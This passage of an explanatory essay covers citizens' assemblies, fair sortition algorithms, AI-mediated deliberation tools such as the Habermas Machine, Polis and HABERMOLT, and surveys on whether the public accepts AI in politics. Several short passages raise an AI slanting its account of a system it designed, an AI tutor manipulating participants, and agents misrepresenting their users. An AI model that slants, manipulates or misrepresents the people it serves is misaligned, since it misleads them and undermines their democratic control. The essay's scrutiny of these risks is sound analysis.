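A newer experiment suggests that assemblies may have no special ability to make decisions seem legitimate. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared them with five other sources of advice across 42 policy issues. The 2,376 participants considered a decision more legitimate with advice from an assembly than with no advice, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. Emphasising that an assembly was representative, or that its members had deliberated, had no noticeable effect. No kind of advice increased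 the perceived legitimacy of referendums, which people already considered more legitimate. Unlike Germann, Graham found that advice did not make people on the losing side more willing to accept the result.

An AI could not earn trust by resembling the public, as British Columbia's assembly did. But Graham's participants evidently valued competence as well, so an AI with a good reputation might gain perceived legitimacy in the way experts do, whether or not it deserved that trust.

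### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that people should not defer even to an assembly that resembles them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she argues that if an assembly's conclusions are treated as binding, everyone else has to obey blindly. She thinks citizens can see the laws as their own, as democracy requires, only if the whole public has a chance to debate and influence those laws.

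She argues that two claims supporters make for assemblies conflict. An assembly is supposed to mirror the population, and its discussions are supposed to filter out uninformed opinions, but the better the filter works, the less the members resemble the people outside. In British Columbia, people who had known little about electoral systems spent most of a year studying them, and then almost all backed one that most of the province had never used. The members had started out like other voters but had become closer to experts, so a voter who hadn't heard the arguments couldn't be sure that she would have reached the same conclusion.

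Hélène Landemore defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). She points out that a large society can't have everyone deliberate about everything, so most people must leave most decisions to others. They already leave them to elected politicians, who are mostly richer and better educated than the people they represent. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve, and an assembly can publish its evidence and take suggestions from outside. Lafont can answer that voters can remove a politician but not the members of an assembly that dissolved after its last meeting.

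Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest a smaller role for assemblies. Voters can use one as a trusted source of information, much as Californians used the insurance industry's endorsements, and still make the decision themselves. This is close to what Lafont would accept, since she doesn't object to assemblies that inform public debate or challenge a government. The British Columbia procedure mostly fits this role, because the assembly's recommendation went to a referendum. But anyone who voted yes only because the assembly recommended it was still taking a shortcut.

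Some defenders also reply that trust is a form of control, because people can withdraw it whenever they stop feeling represented. This is the weakest of the replies, because someone who stops trusting an assembly still has to obey the electoral law it designed.

Lafont's objection is stronger in most respects when applied to an AI. No citizen could have been in the AI's place, and the AI won't have to live under the rules it recommends. A member of British Columbia's assembly who chose a bad system would have had to vote under it for years. An AI can imitate a farmer from the regional party's heartland, but it doesn't share the interests that were the reason to trust someone like her. Landemore's comparison with politicians does little to weaken the objection to an AI, because politicians have to win elections.

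The objection is weaker in one respect. The 160 members in British Columbia could not answer questions from millions of voters, but an AI can explain its reasoning to each voter for as long as they like, so voters who defer to it can do so less blindly. But an AI may slant its account of the system it designed. The same problem arises if assembly members rely on an AI to explain electoral systems, because voters would then be trusting people like themselves who were trusting the AI.

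### The algorithms that choose the members

People who volunteer for citizens' assemblies differ from the general public, so an assembly won't be representative unless organisers take steps to make it so. Only about 7 percent of those invited in British Columbia agreed to take part. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that in Lisbon, where organisers did not use quotas, members were more likely than the public to have white-collar jobs and more formal education, as elected officials are.

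Most organisers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. Quotas conflict with the other attraction of a lottery, which is that everyone has the same chance. Suppose 75 men and 25 women volunteer for 20 seats, and half the seats must go to women. Each woman then has a 40 percent chance and each man about 13 percent. With only one quota, organisers can do little to even out the chances. When several quotas overlap, how unequal the chances are depends heavily on the algorithm that picks the members.

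A small example shows why. Ten people volunteer for two seats, which must go to one man and one woman, one of them under 40 and the other over. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, four older women and four younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, but any of the older women can serve with any of the younger men, which makes 17 possible panels. If the organisers picked one of the 17 at random, the younger woman would have a 6 percent chance of serving, compared with 24 percent for each older woman. They could instead give all ten people a 20 percent chance by choosing the younger woman and the older man one time in five, and picking at random from the other 16 pairs the rest of the time.

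*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding such solutions for real assemblies. The algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool has too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, works out the fairest lottery among them, and looks for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It repeats this until it can prove that no such panel exists.

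In the largest of the ten assemblies studied, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, giving them an average chance of selection of 6.4 percent. An older algorithm gave some volunteers a chance of at most 0.03 percent, effectively excluding them. A newer algorithm, LEXIMIN, gave everybody at least 2.6 percent. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

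Volunteers who aren't chosen have to trust the organisers that the computer gave them a fair chance. Trust in organisers can be misplaced. In 2018 Ireland's assembly admitted that a recruiter had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) describes a way to make the draw public. The computer produces 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas, numbered from 000 to 999, and the organisers publish an anonymised list. Then they draw three numbered balls from lottery machines in front of an audience to choose one panel. A volunteer listed on 47 of the panels knows that her chance is 4.7 percent. Organisers in Michigan tried this in 2020. In tests on 11 real pools of volunteers, limiting the lottery to a fixed number of panels barely reduced fairness.

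LEXIMIN can also restrict who serves together. In the example with ten volunteers, it could give everyone a 20 percent chance by dividing the older women and younger men into four fixed couples, so that each woman could serve with only one of the men. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found that LEXIMIN's panels tend to be less varied as a result. They propose drawing from all valid panels with equal probability. The principle is easy to understand, because it amounts to picking people at random, starting again if the group misses a quota, and stopping at the first group that meets them all. Their program gets the same result much faster.

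The new method lowers some people's chances, as it did the younger woman's. Across 47 real pools, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection averaged 3.4 percent under the new method and 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version that aims for LEXIMIN's more equal chances while spreading them over as many panels as possible, but it takes longer to run and handled only 48 of 86 pools. The Sortition Foundation's *Why Sortition Algorithms?* suggests that a little less fairness may be worth accepting for a method the public can understand. Players in DeepMind's common-pool experiment seemed to feel similarly about the simple rule.

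*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that volunteers can cheat because they report their own characteristics. Someone who falsely claims to belong to a scarce group can greatly improve her chances of selection. Under LEXIMIN, a liar in a large enough pool can almost guarantee herself a seat, though de Azevedo and Gölz prove that their own method limits this under certain assumptions. A party with a lot to lose from a new electoral law would have good reason to coach its supporters to lie.

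These algorithms are a rare case of software that already helps decide who takes part in a democratic institution. They have caused little controversy, perhaps partly because their role is so limited. People choose the quotas, the software finds panels that meet them, and a public lottery can make the final choice. But the quotas are political. If the deadlocked parliament set up an assembly of 100 with quotas for age, gender and education, about six members would support the regional party, though by chance it could be only two or three. Germann recommends quotas for people's views on the issue, which organisers rarely use. These would guarantee the region its six seats. No selection algorithm can determine whether six is enough for the people with the most to lose.

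### Assemblies about AI

Organisers have begun to use AI to moderate discussions and draft statements in citizens' assemblies, and AI is also becoming a topic for assemblies to discuss. About 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on responsible digital technology. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) reports that two specialists from FARI, an AI institute run by the city's universities, would advise the residents and help analyse their proposals. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in July 2026, wants community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

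The most ambitious proposal is in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They argue that AI companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but that each fears the others will carry on. The companies and governments therefore need a way to verify what their rivals are doing and a witness all sides can believe. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and national governments.

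Such an assembly would be much harder to set up than British Columbia's. There is no world voters' list to draw members from, and organisers would have to decide whether to set quotas by population, which would give India and China more than a third of the seats. There is also no world electorate to vote on the recommendations in a referendum. Lafont's objection would apply fully, since billions of people who had never heard the discussion could only defer to the assembly or hope that their governments ignored it.

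## What have trials of AI-mediated deliberation shown?

A citizens' assembly can include a few hundred people at most, so nearly everyone affected by its recommendations misses the discussion. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system summarises what participants say, moderates their discussion or drafts common statements based on their views, and it can read far more contributions than a human chair could. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including some who had worked on Democratic AI, built the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas.

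### How the Habermas Machine works

The system acts like a mediator who talks to each side separately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of about five people in Britain. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about fifteen minutes:

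1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging by what he or she wrote.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the statements that do best.
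5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Habermas Machine's simulated election uses a ranking method that prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three members of a group each prefer a slightly different wording of the same compromise, while two prefer a rival statement. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes against one for each wording. The method instead compares statements in pairs, so every version of the compromise beats the rival by three to two.

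In that election, however, the second model fills in everybody's ballot. If it misreads people who write in non-standard English, their votes go to statements they don't like. They can still rank the finalists themselves, but a statement they would have preferred may already have been eliminated.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people took part. To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the others. These mediators were trained and received a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. Participants still chose the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ reliably on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's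 view. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their work after critiques, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI would compare with an experienced mediator who had more time.

The critiques mattered. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. They might have done so merely because they had put more work into it, so in another test the researchers generated some of the revised statements without showing the system the critiques. Participants ranked those statements lower.

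Participants also came to agree more. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, which is equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split. In a separate experiment, 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their agreement didn't change. Working towards a common text therefore seems to increase agreement in a way that just learning other people's views does not. The mediator may not need to be an AI, though, because opinions converged in much the same way in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

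Participants said they hadn't changed their minds in 60 percent of rounds and had moved closer to the group in 30 percent. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew somewhat more often than the minority.

To see whose opinions shaped the statements, the researchers used software to place each text on a line from full disagreement to full agreement. They then calculated what mixture of the majority's and minority's positions would produce the group statement. On average, the minority's position had 29 percent of the weight in the first drafts and 36 percent after the critiques. If the majority stood at +10 and the minority at −10, those weights would put the statements at +4.2 and +2.8. Minorities made up 29 percent of participants on average, so their weight was proportional in the first drafts and more than proportional in the revisions. However, the method measures only how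 far a statement leans, so a revised statement could be closer to the minority because it was vaguer, even if it included none of the minority's reasons.

Finally, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements had caused the changes. But the participants didn't hear from experts, and the system doesn't check facts, so they could just as well have agreed on something false.

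### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic reforms struggle to achieve political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation at the same time. A referendum lets everyone take part and counts them equally, but many voters will have given the question little thought. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal time to think but leaves out nearly everybody else. An open online forum can have many participants and real arguments, but the people with the most time and the best organisation dominate it.

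*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reassesses the Habermas Machine and examines whether AI could ease this trilemma. It is more cautious than the 2024 paper. On participation, it notes that language models can now take in thousands of opinions at once, but the experiments never went beyond small groups. A statement written to please a thousand people may be short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether it rested on opinions the AI had made up.

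Their most promising answer is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could read the statements at every level and see where a point had been dropped.

This would make the result easier to check, but it gives whoever assigns the seats a power rather like that of drawing electoral districts. Suppose 60 of the thousand residents support the regional party from the deadlocked parliament. If the organisers seat everyone at random, about 54 tables will have none of these supporters and about 34 will have exactly one, who may not get a concern about the region into the table's statement. If the 60 sit together, they will fill six tables, and all six statements will include the concern.

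On equality, the reassessment recommends letting participants see and correct the rankings the system predicted for them. On deliberation, it suggests giving people balanced information or an AI tutor before they write, but warns that a tutor that builds rapport can also manipulate them. It also concedes that the system depends on people writing what they really think, and that nobody yet knows how well it would work if a party told its supporters to exaggerate.

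### What the critics object to

A system that searches for statements everyone will endorse may favour whatever the fewest people object to. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but thinks that using AI to generate consensus raises problems about what kind of agreement it produces, whom that agreement includes morally and what idea of rationality it assumes. The reassessment's general answer to such worries is that common ground need not be a shared conviction, because a statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people can endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This answer works well for a report but less well for a law, because an electoral statute has to set a numerical threshold and can't just record that the country disagrees about it.

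Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine relies on a very thin idea of deliberation. Participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They never have to defend a view to somebody who rejects it, so if they change their minds, it isn't because another citizen argued them into it. Participants in the experiments also didn't choose the questions. A language model generated them from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments.

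Part of this is easy to fix, since a group could bring its own questions, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges. He also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises total approval. That fits a 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 version, which uses only the order in which people rank the statements. The lack of argument between participants is harder to fix. Tessler and colleagues defend private writing because people may be franker when nobody can judge them, and they report that participants often felt they had learned about other views. But they accept that this format gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. They suggest that a human facilitator could use the AI's drafts in an ordinary meeting, which would bring back the argument but would also make the process slower and smaller again.

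*AI and Democratic Publics*, by Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han for the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises a more political objection, that deliberative approaches tend to assume away the competition for power between factions. The Habermas Machine takes input only from individuals, not from parties or trade unions. Yet the regional party's voters may need their party more than a fair hearing as individuals, because a party can refuse to support a government until it gets something in return. Even if an AI gave those voters 36 percent of the weight in a statement, they would have nothing to bargain with.

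The reassessment suggests, as a more speculative use, that parties could negotiate the wording of a bill through such a system. This would bring back the factions, but also their reasons to bluff. Conflict between organised groups isn't always worth preserving either, since it has left the deadlocked parliament without a budget.

Participants may also have trusted the AI for the wrong reasons. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that trust in the Habermas Machine may come from a misunderstanding of its design choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. People might find the results less objective if they knew that somebody had to make these choices. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, but that knowledge may be what made the statements look impartial. The reassessment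 raises the opposite concern, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it does well, and recommends explaining how the system works. An experiment could test both concerns by giving some groups a full account of the design choices and telling others only that an AI had written the text.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a remedy that would give participants more to rely on than general trust. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions that seem to have influenced it, partly by removing a contribution, generating the clause again and seeing what changes. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and every statement would include a line naming the remaining conflicts. The system would choose among drafts using a score that adds up endorsement, coverage of the main opinions and attention to minorities,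 and subtracts points for omitting important criticisms. Somebody must decide how much each part counts, and Zaghouani wants participants' representatives to help set the limits before the discussion starts. Nobody has yet tested this design on a real group.

### Habermas's own conditions

The 2024 paper explains the machine's name by saying that Habermas expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. His view is more demanding, since he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discussion. Such a discussion excludes nobody who has something relevant to contribute and gives everyone an equal chance to speak. Participants mean what they say and are moved only by the better argument, not by threats or pressure. Real discussions can only approximate these conditions. Palomo Hernández adds that Habermas called consensus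 "unattainable" in a 2022 article, and that he expects people to aim at agreement while treating every result, and even the procedure, as open to challenge.

The Habermas Machine does well on equal voice and freedom from pressure. Everyone gets the same five minutes and nobody can interrupt, whereas confident speakers would take up most of a village hall meeting. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

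The virtual assembly did less well on inclusion, because it discussed asylum policy without any guarantee that an asylum seeker was taking part. A human assembly recruited in the same way would have the same fault. Participants could easily be sincere because their answers had no consequences.

The machine falls furthest short of Habermas's requirement that the better argument should decide the outcome. Participants may read one another's reasons in the group statement, but they can't ask the person who gave a reason to explain it, or tell that person it is false. The machine picks statements by predicted approval, and people may approve of a statement because it contains a good argument or because it is too vague to dislike. Participants also can't change the procedure. By Habermas's standard, then, an agreement reached through the machine shows that the participants find a compromise acceptable,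 but it would still need a public debate before it could justify a law.

### Maps, slates and delegates

On Polis, an open-source platform that is older than today's language models, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which gives them less opportunity to quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that all the groups support, rather than trying to write a common statement.

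Polis ranks statements by roughly multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose participants form a group of 60 and a group of 40. Everyone in the larger group agrees with one statement and everyone in the smaller group rejects it, while a second statement has the support of 55 percent of each group. A simple count would put the first statement ahead, 60 percent to 55. Polis puts the second ahead, because the first scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the second 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. A minority large enough to form its own group can therefore keep a statement off the top of the list. A smaller minority can't rely on this, because the software may put its members in a group with other people.

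The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, when vTaiwan, a project in which volunteer programmers worked with the government, used it in a debate about Uber. Participants divided into supporters and opponents of the company, but most people in both camps agreed on some points, such as insurance for passengers. The following year the government adopted rules that let app-based services operate with licensed drivers. Officials still had to turn the shared opinions into regulations and negotiate with Uber and the taxi trade.

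*Generative social choice*, a method developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, produces several statements instead of one and guarantees that they represent people proportionally. If 100 people have written their opinions and the organisers want five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The AI looks for the statement that some group of 20 would like best, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the search with the remaining people until everyone has a statement. The guarantee means that 20 people can't all end up with statements they rate below, say, 4 out of 5 if there is a possible statement that all of them would rate 4 or higher.

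The mathematical proof assumes that the AI always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly, so with a real model the guarantee is only approximate. The number of statements also works like an electoral threshold. With ten statements, a group needs 10 percent of the participants to be sure of protection, so the regional party's 6 percent would be too few unless the number of statements rose to 17. A committee choosing the length of a report would therefore also be deciding, perhaps without realizing it, which minorities had a right to appear in it.

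All these designs still need people to read and write. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose common statements and rank them. The winning statement can change whenever an agent joins or a user corrects something. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

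Agents in the same deliberation tended to write similar opinions. Low and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinct opinions. The agents may have been filling gaps in their information about users with the underlying model's typical responses, in which case the opinions of a large group of agents would partly reflect that one model rather than the many users they represent.

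Users are supposed to catch such mistakes. They can edit everything, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. An agent can go on misrepresenting an inattentive user for years, without the risk of losing the next election that an elected representative faces for misreading the voters.

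Low and colleagues also found that statements which represented the agents well tended to be too general to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two language models judge the results. Telling an AI to be specific produced the most practical statements, which the two judges scored 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the site's own method. But one judge rated the specific statements as much less representative of the agents than an ordinary AI summary, while the other rated them as much more representative. A conflict between being representative and being practical is plausible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on which model did the judging, and no human users judged the statements.

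### What governments have tried

In 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, asked residents what the area should be like in 25 years. According to PBS, nearly 8,000 people took part over 33 days, about a tenth of the city's population. They used Polis to submit about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. The average participant therefore voted on roughly 130 of the ideas, or about 3 percent. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then sorted the ideas into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

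Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Eight thousand participants is a great improvement, but they chose to take part, so a randomly selected assembly might have given different answers.

The county had already organised local volunteers into eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health. The groups read the residents' ideas, added their own and made recommendations. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which Gorman's initiative presented to the county's governing body in April 2026, turns these recommendations into nine priorities, one of which includes developing the riverfront. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* had reported that more than 80 percent of the feedback on reusing the riverfront was positive, so the plan matches what residents said on this point.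 The votes may not have put it there, though, since local leaders had been discussing the area's future since 2023 and might have chosen the riverfront anyway.

There is little evidence on how much work AI-mediated deliberation takes or saves. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that AI saved 28 days of work in analysing the answers and writing the report. This is a vendor's estimate about its own product, and it excludes the time volunteers spent in monthly meetings. Google Cloud also reports that 83 percent of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan, but this measures their expectations more than the quality of the plan.

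California has tried something similar at state level with Engaged California, a programme that began with survivors of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* says that survivors spent six months setting out their needs and priorities, and that this produced an action plan stressing infrastructure, communications and financial support. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025), Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees the pilot as evidence that state-led public engagement can be responsive and constructive. However, Weinberg seems to have some part in the programme, since a post on democracy.community about one of his articles thanks readers for helping to improve it.

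In a second round in 2026, California asked residents how AI was affecting their work. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026) reported plans for a smaller, representative group to hold live follow-up discussions later that year.

A bill in the California Legislature would make it easier to check whether anyone acts on an action plan. According to a legislative analysis, the bill would require a report on each deliberation that covers who took part, which platform they used, what they recommended, and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. The State Assembly passed it in 2026, but it still needed the approval of the Senate and the governor. Residents could use these reports to compare what they asked for with what they got. Warren County's plan doesn't allow that comparison for most of the 4,000 ideas submitted there.

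Weinberg has also become more critical of the tools. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), he credits AI with helping Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long answers about a disputed land-use question. But he warns that AI summaries tend to overstate agreement and lose unusual views. The same risk arises when an AI sorts public submissions on a constitution. He adds that there is no international standard for such tools and that public bodies often lack the staff to check what vendors sell them. He would bar any tool that protects dissenting and rare contributions less well than human analysts do. This is a sensible test, and a city could run it cheaply by giving the same few hundred comments to the software and to two trained readers.

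### Opinions about rules, and rules

None of these trials designed a political institution. The Habermas Machine produced statements about matters such as the voting age, and the governments collected priorities. Taiwan's taxi rules came closest to a design, but officials wrote them. One of Warren County's nine priorities is to continue the planning in five-year cycles with regular feedback from residents. This might become an institution if the county sets rules for who takes part and what officials must do with the feedback.

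The gap matters because people can agree on a statement without agreeing on a rule. If the deadlocked country put its problem to the Habermas Machine, nearly everyone might endorse a statement that governments should form quickly and that parliament should reflect how people voted. But those are the two goals the committee had already given the AI. The disagreement starts with the 5 percent threshold and the regional party's loss of nine seats, and a system that searches for wide approval may leave both out because including them could reduce approval.

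Players in DeepMind's Democratic AI experiment lived under a rule they couldn't discuss. In its Habermas Machine experiments, participants gave reasons for their views but didn't have to live under the result. A trial of institutional design would have to let people both discuss a rule and live under it, and it could start on a smaller scale than a country. Tessler and colleagues suggest universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations as early users of AI mediation.

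Suppose 60 housing cooperatives need new rules for electing their boards. Researchers could randomly assign 30 to an AI mediator and 30 to a human one. Each cooperative would agree beforehand on who may propose amendments and what majority the rules need. The mediator would have to write complete rules, including who settles a disputed election, and members would vote on that text instead of a summary of its aims. Because the election winners would control real money, some members would try to mislead the mediator, and the researchers could find out how often they succeeded.

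The trial would also have to run for several elections. Members who lost the first one might accept the rules out of politeness or because they hadn't yet noticed how the rules affected them. By the third, they would know, and the researchers could count how many of them still voted, stood for the board or had got a rule changed.

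## Do people accept AI in political decisions as legitimate?

On the whole, people object less to an AI that advises politicians than to one that replaces them, though they are not keen on either. Researchers have measured this perceived legitimacy by asking people what they think of AI in political decisions, usually in surveys or in experiments built around a short fictional story. Nobody has yet followed a group of people through several elections under rules that an AI wrote.

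### Advising politicians or replacing them

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, analysed answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan whom they surveyed in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI or robots that make decisions in place of politicians averaged 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest score to replacing politicians, and almost half gave it to helping members of parliament.

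These averages leave out people who skipped a question or answered "don't know", who made up a quarter of the British sample and about a fifth of the Japanese one. People without a settled opinion are probably the easiest to persuade, so the public as a whole may be less firmly opposed than the averages suggest. The word "robots" may also have put some people off.

According to IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries found that more than half of Europeans favoured replacing national MPs with AI. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported that the proposal was to replace only some MPs, and that majorities opposed it in Britain (69 percent), the Netherlands (56 percent) and Germany (54 percent). In a 2019 survey for the same university's research centre,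 only 25 percent of Europeans had favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Support may have doubled in two years, but the difference in wording is a likelier explanation, since people who dislike politicians may welcome having fewer of them regardless of what replaces them.

Newer figures are less favourable, though none is based on the 2021 question. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a 2023 German survey in which about 15 percent of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 percent of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI, and 81 percent would not trust an AI to manage their money. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence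 is developing too fast* (2026). All these opinions are compatible with wanting parliament to consult an AI about electoral systems.

### One budget, three decision-makers

General questions may mostly measure how people feel about technology. Experiments measure attitudes toward political decisions more directly by describing a particular decision and varying who makes it.

Two of the researchers behind the German article had run such an experiment in April 2019. They showed 572 members of a volunteer panel the same chart of how the European Union divides its budget. One group read that EU politicians had decided on this division, another that an AI had decided on it alone, and a third that an AI had suggested it and politicians had passed it.

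Lünich and colleagues ran the later experiment, on choosing sites for wind turbines, with 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022. In one version, an AI proposed sites and the regional authority approved them. In the other, a citizens' council chose the areas, also subject to the authority's approval.

Participants in both experiments rated input, throughput and output legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much lower the ratings were with AI than with EU politicians in the first experiment and with the citizens' council in the second.

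| What participants rated | EU budget: AI alone | EU budget: AI suggests, politicians pass | Wind turbines: AI proposes, officials approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.23 lower |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Whether the decision would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
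| Whether they accepted and agreed with the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Participants liked the same budget less when they thought an AI alone had decided on it. In DeepMind's Democratic AI experiment, players didn't know that an AI had written one of the rules, so they may have liked its rule more than they would have if they had known.

When politicians had the final say, participants still rated decision-making with AI lower only on citizen participation. In the first experiment, they gave EU politicians an average of just 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens have a say, which left little room for AI to score lower. The second experiment compared AI with a body that exists to give citizens a voice, and Lünich and colleagues note that the gap might be smaller against an ordinary planning office. They add that the two versions differed in how citizens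 took part, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of AI.

The AI in the wind story took account of data on local acceptance of turbines. Participants still thought citizens had less of a say than with a council, perhaps because people don't feel consulted when an AI uses data about their views. If so, an AI might get little credit for using detailed data about voters' preferences to design an electoral system.

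The experiment found no clear difference, and this is unlikely to be because it was too small. On the fairness of the process, the true gap plausibly lay between about 0.1 points in the AI's favour and 0.1 points against it.

Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a crisis makes people more willing to accept AI. Half the participants read a warning from Germany's economics minister that energy could be used as a weapon. The warning made no detectable difference to any rating. However, Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and even participants who didn't read the warning saw national security as moderately important to the decision. The experiment doesn't show that desperation would make voters more willing to accept an AI's help in the case of the deadlocked parliament with no budget for two years.

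Both experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Participants had to imagine an AI that most of them had never used, and people who now use one every day might answer differently.

### Faster service, less control

A newer British experiment suggests that people can become both more trusting and more uneasy. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed responses from 1,198 people who each read three short accounts of government work on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some accounts, officials did the work as they do now. In others, an AI handled routine tasks and brought practical benefits.

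Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But participants' sense that people were losing control over government also rose, by 0.36 points from 4.14. Both increases appeared for all three kinds of work.

Other participants read about the same benefits and one drawback, which was either that the government would come to depend on the AI, that the AI's decisions would be hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Each drawback raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and left trust lower than when officials did the work. Between 66 and 71 percent of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for the danger that early gains encourage governments to use more AI and the public notices the drawbacks only later.

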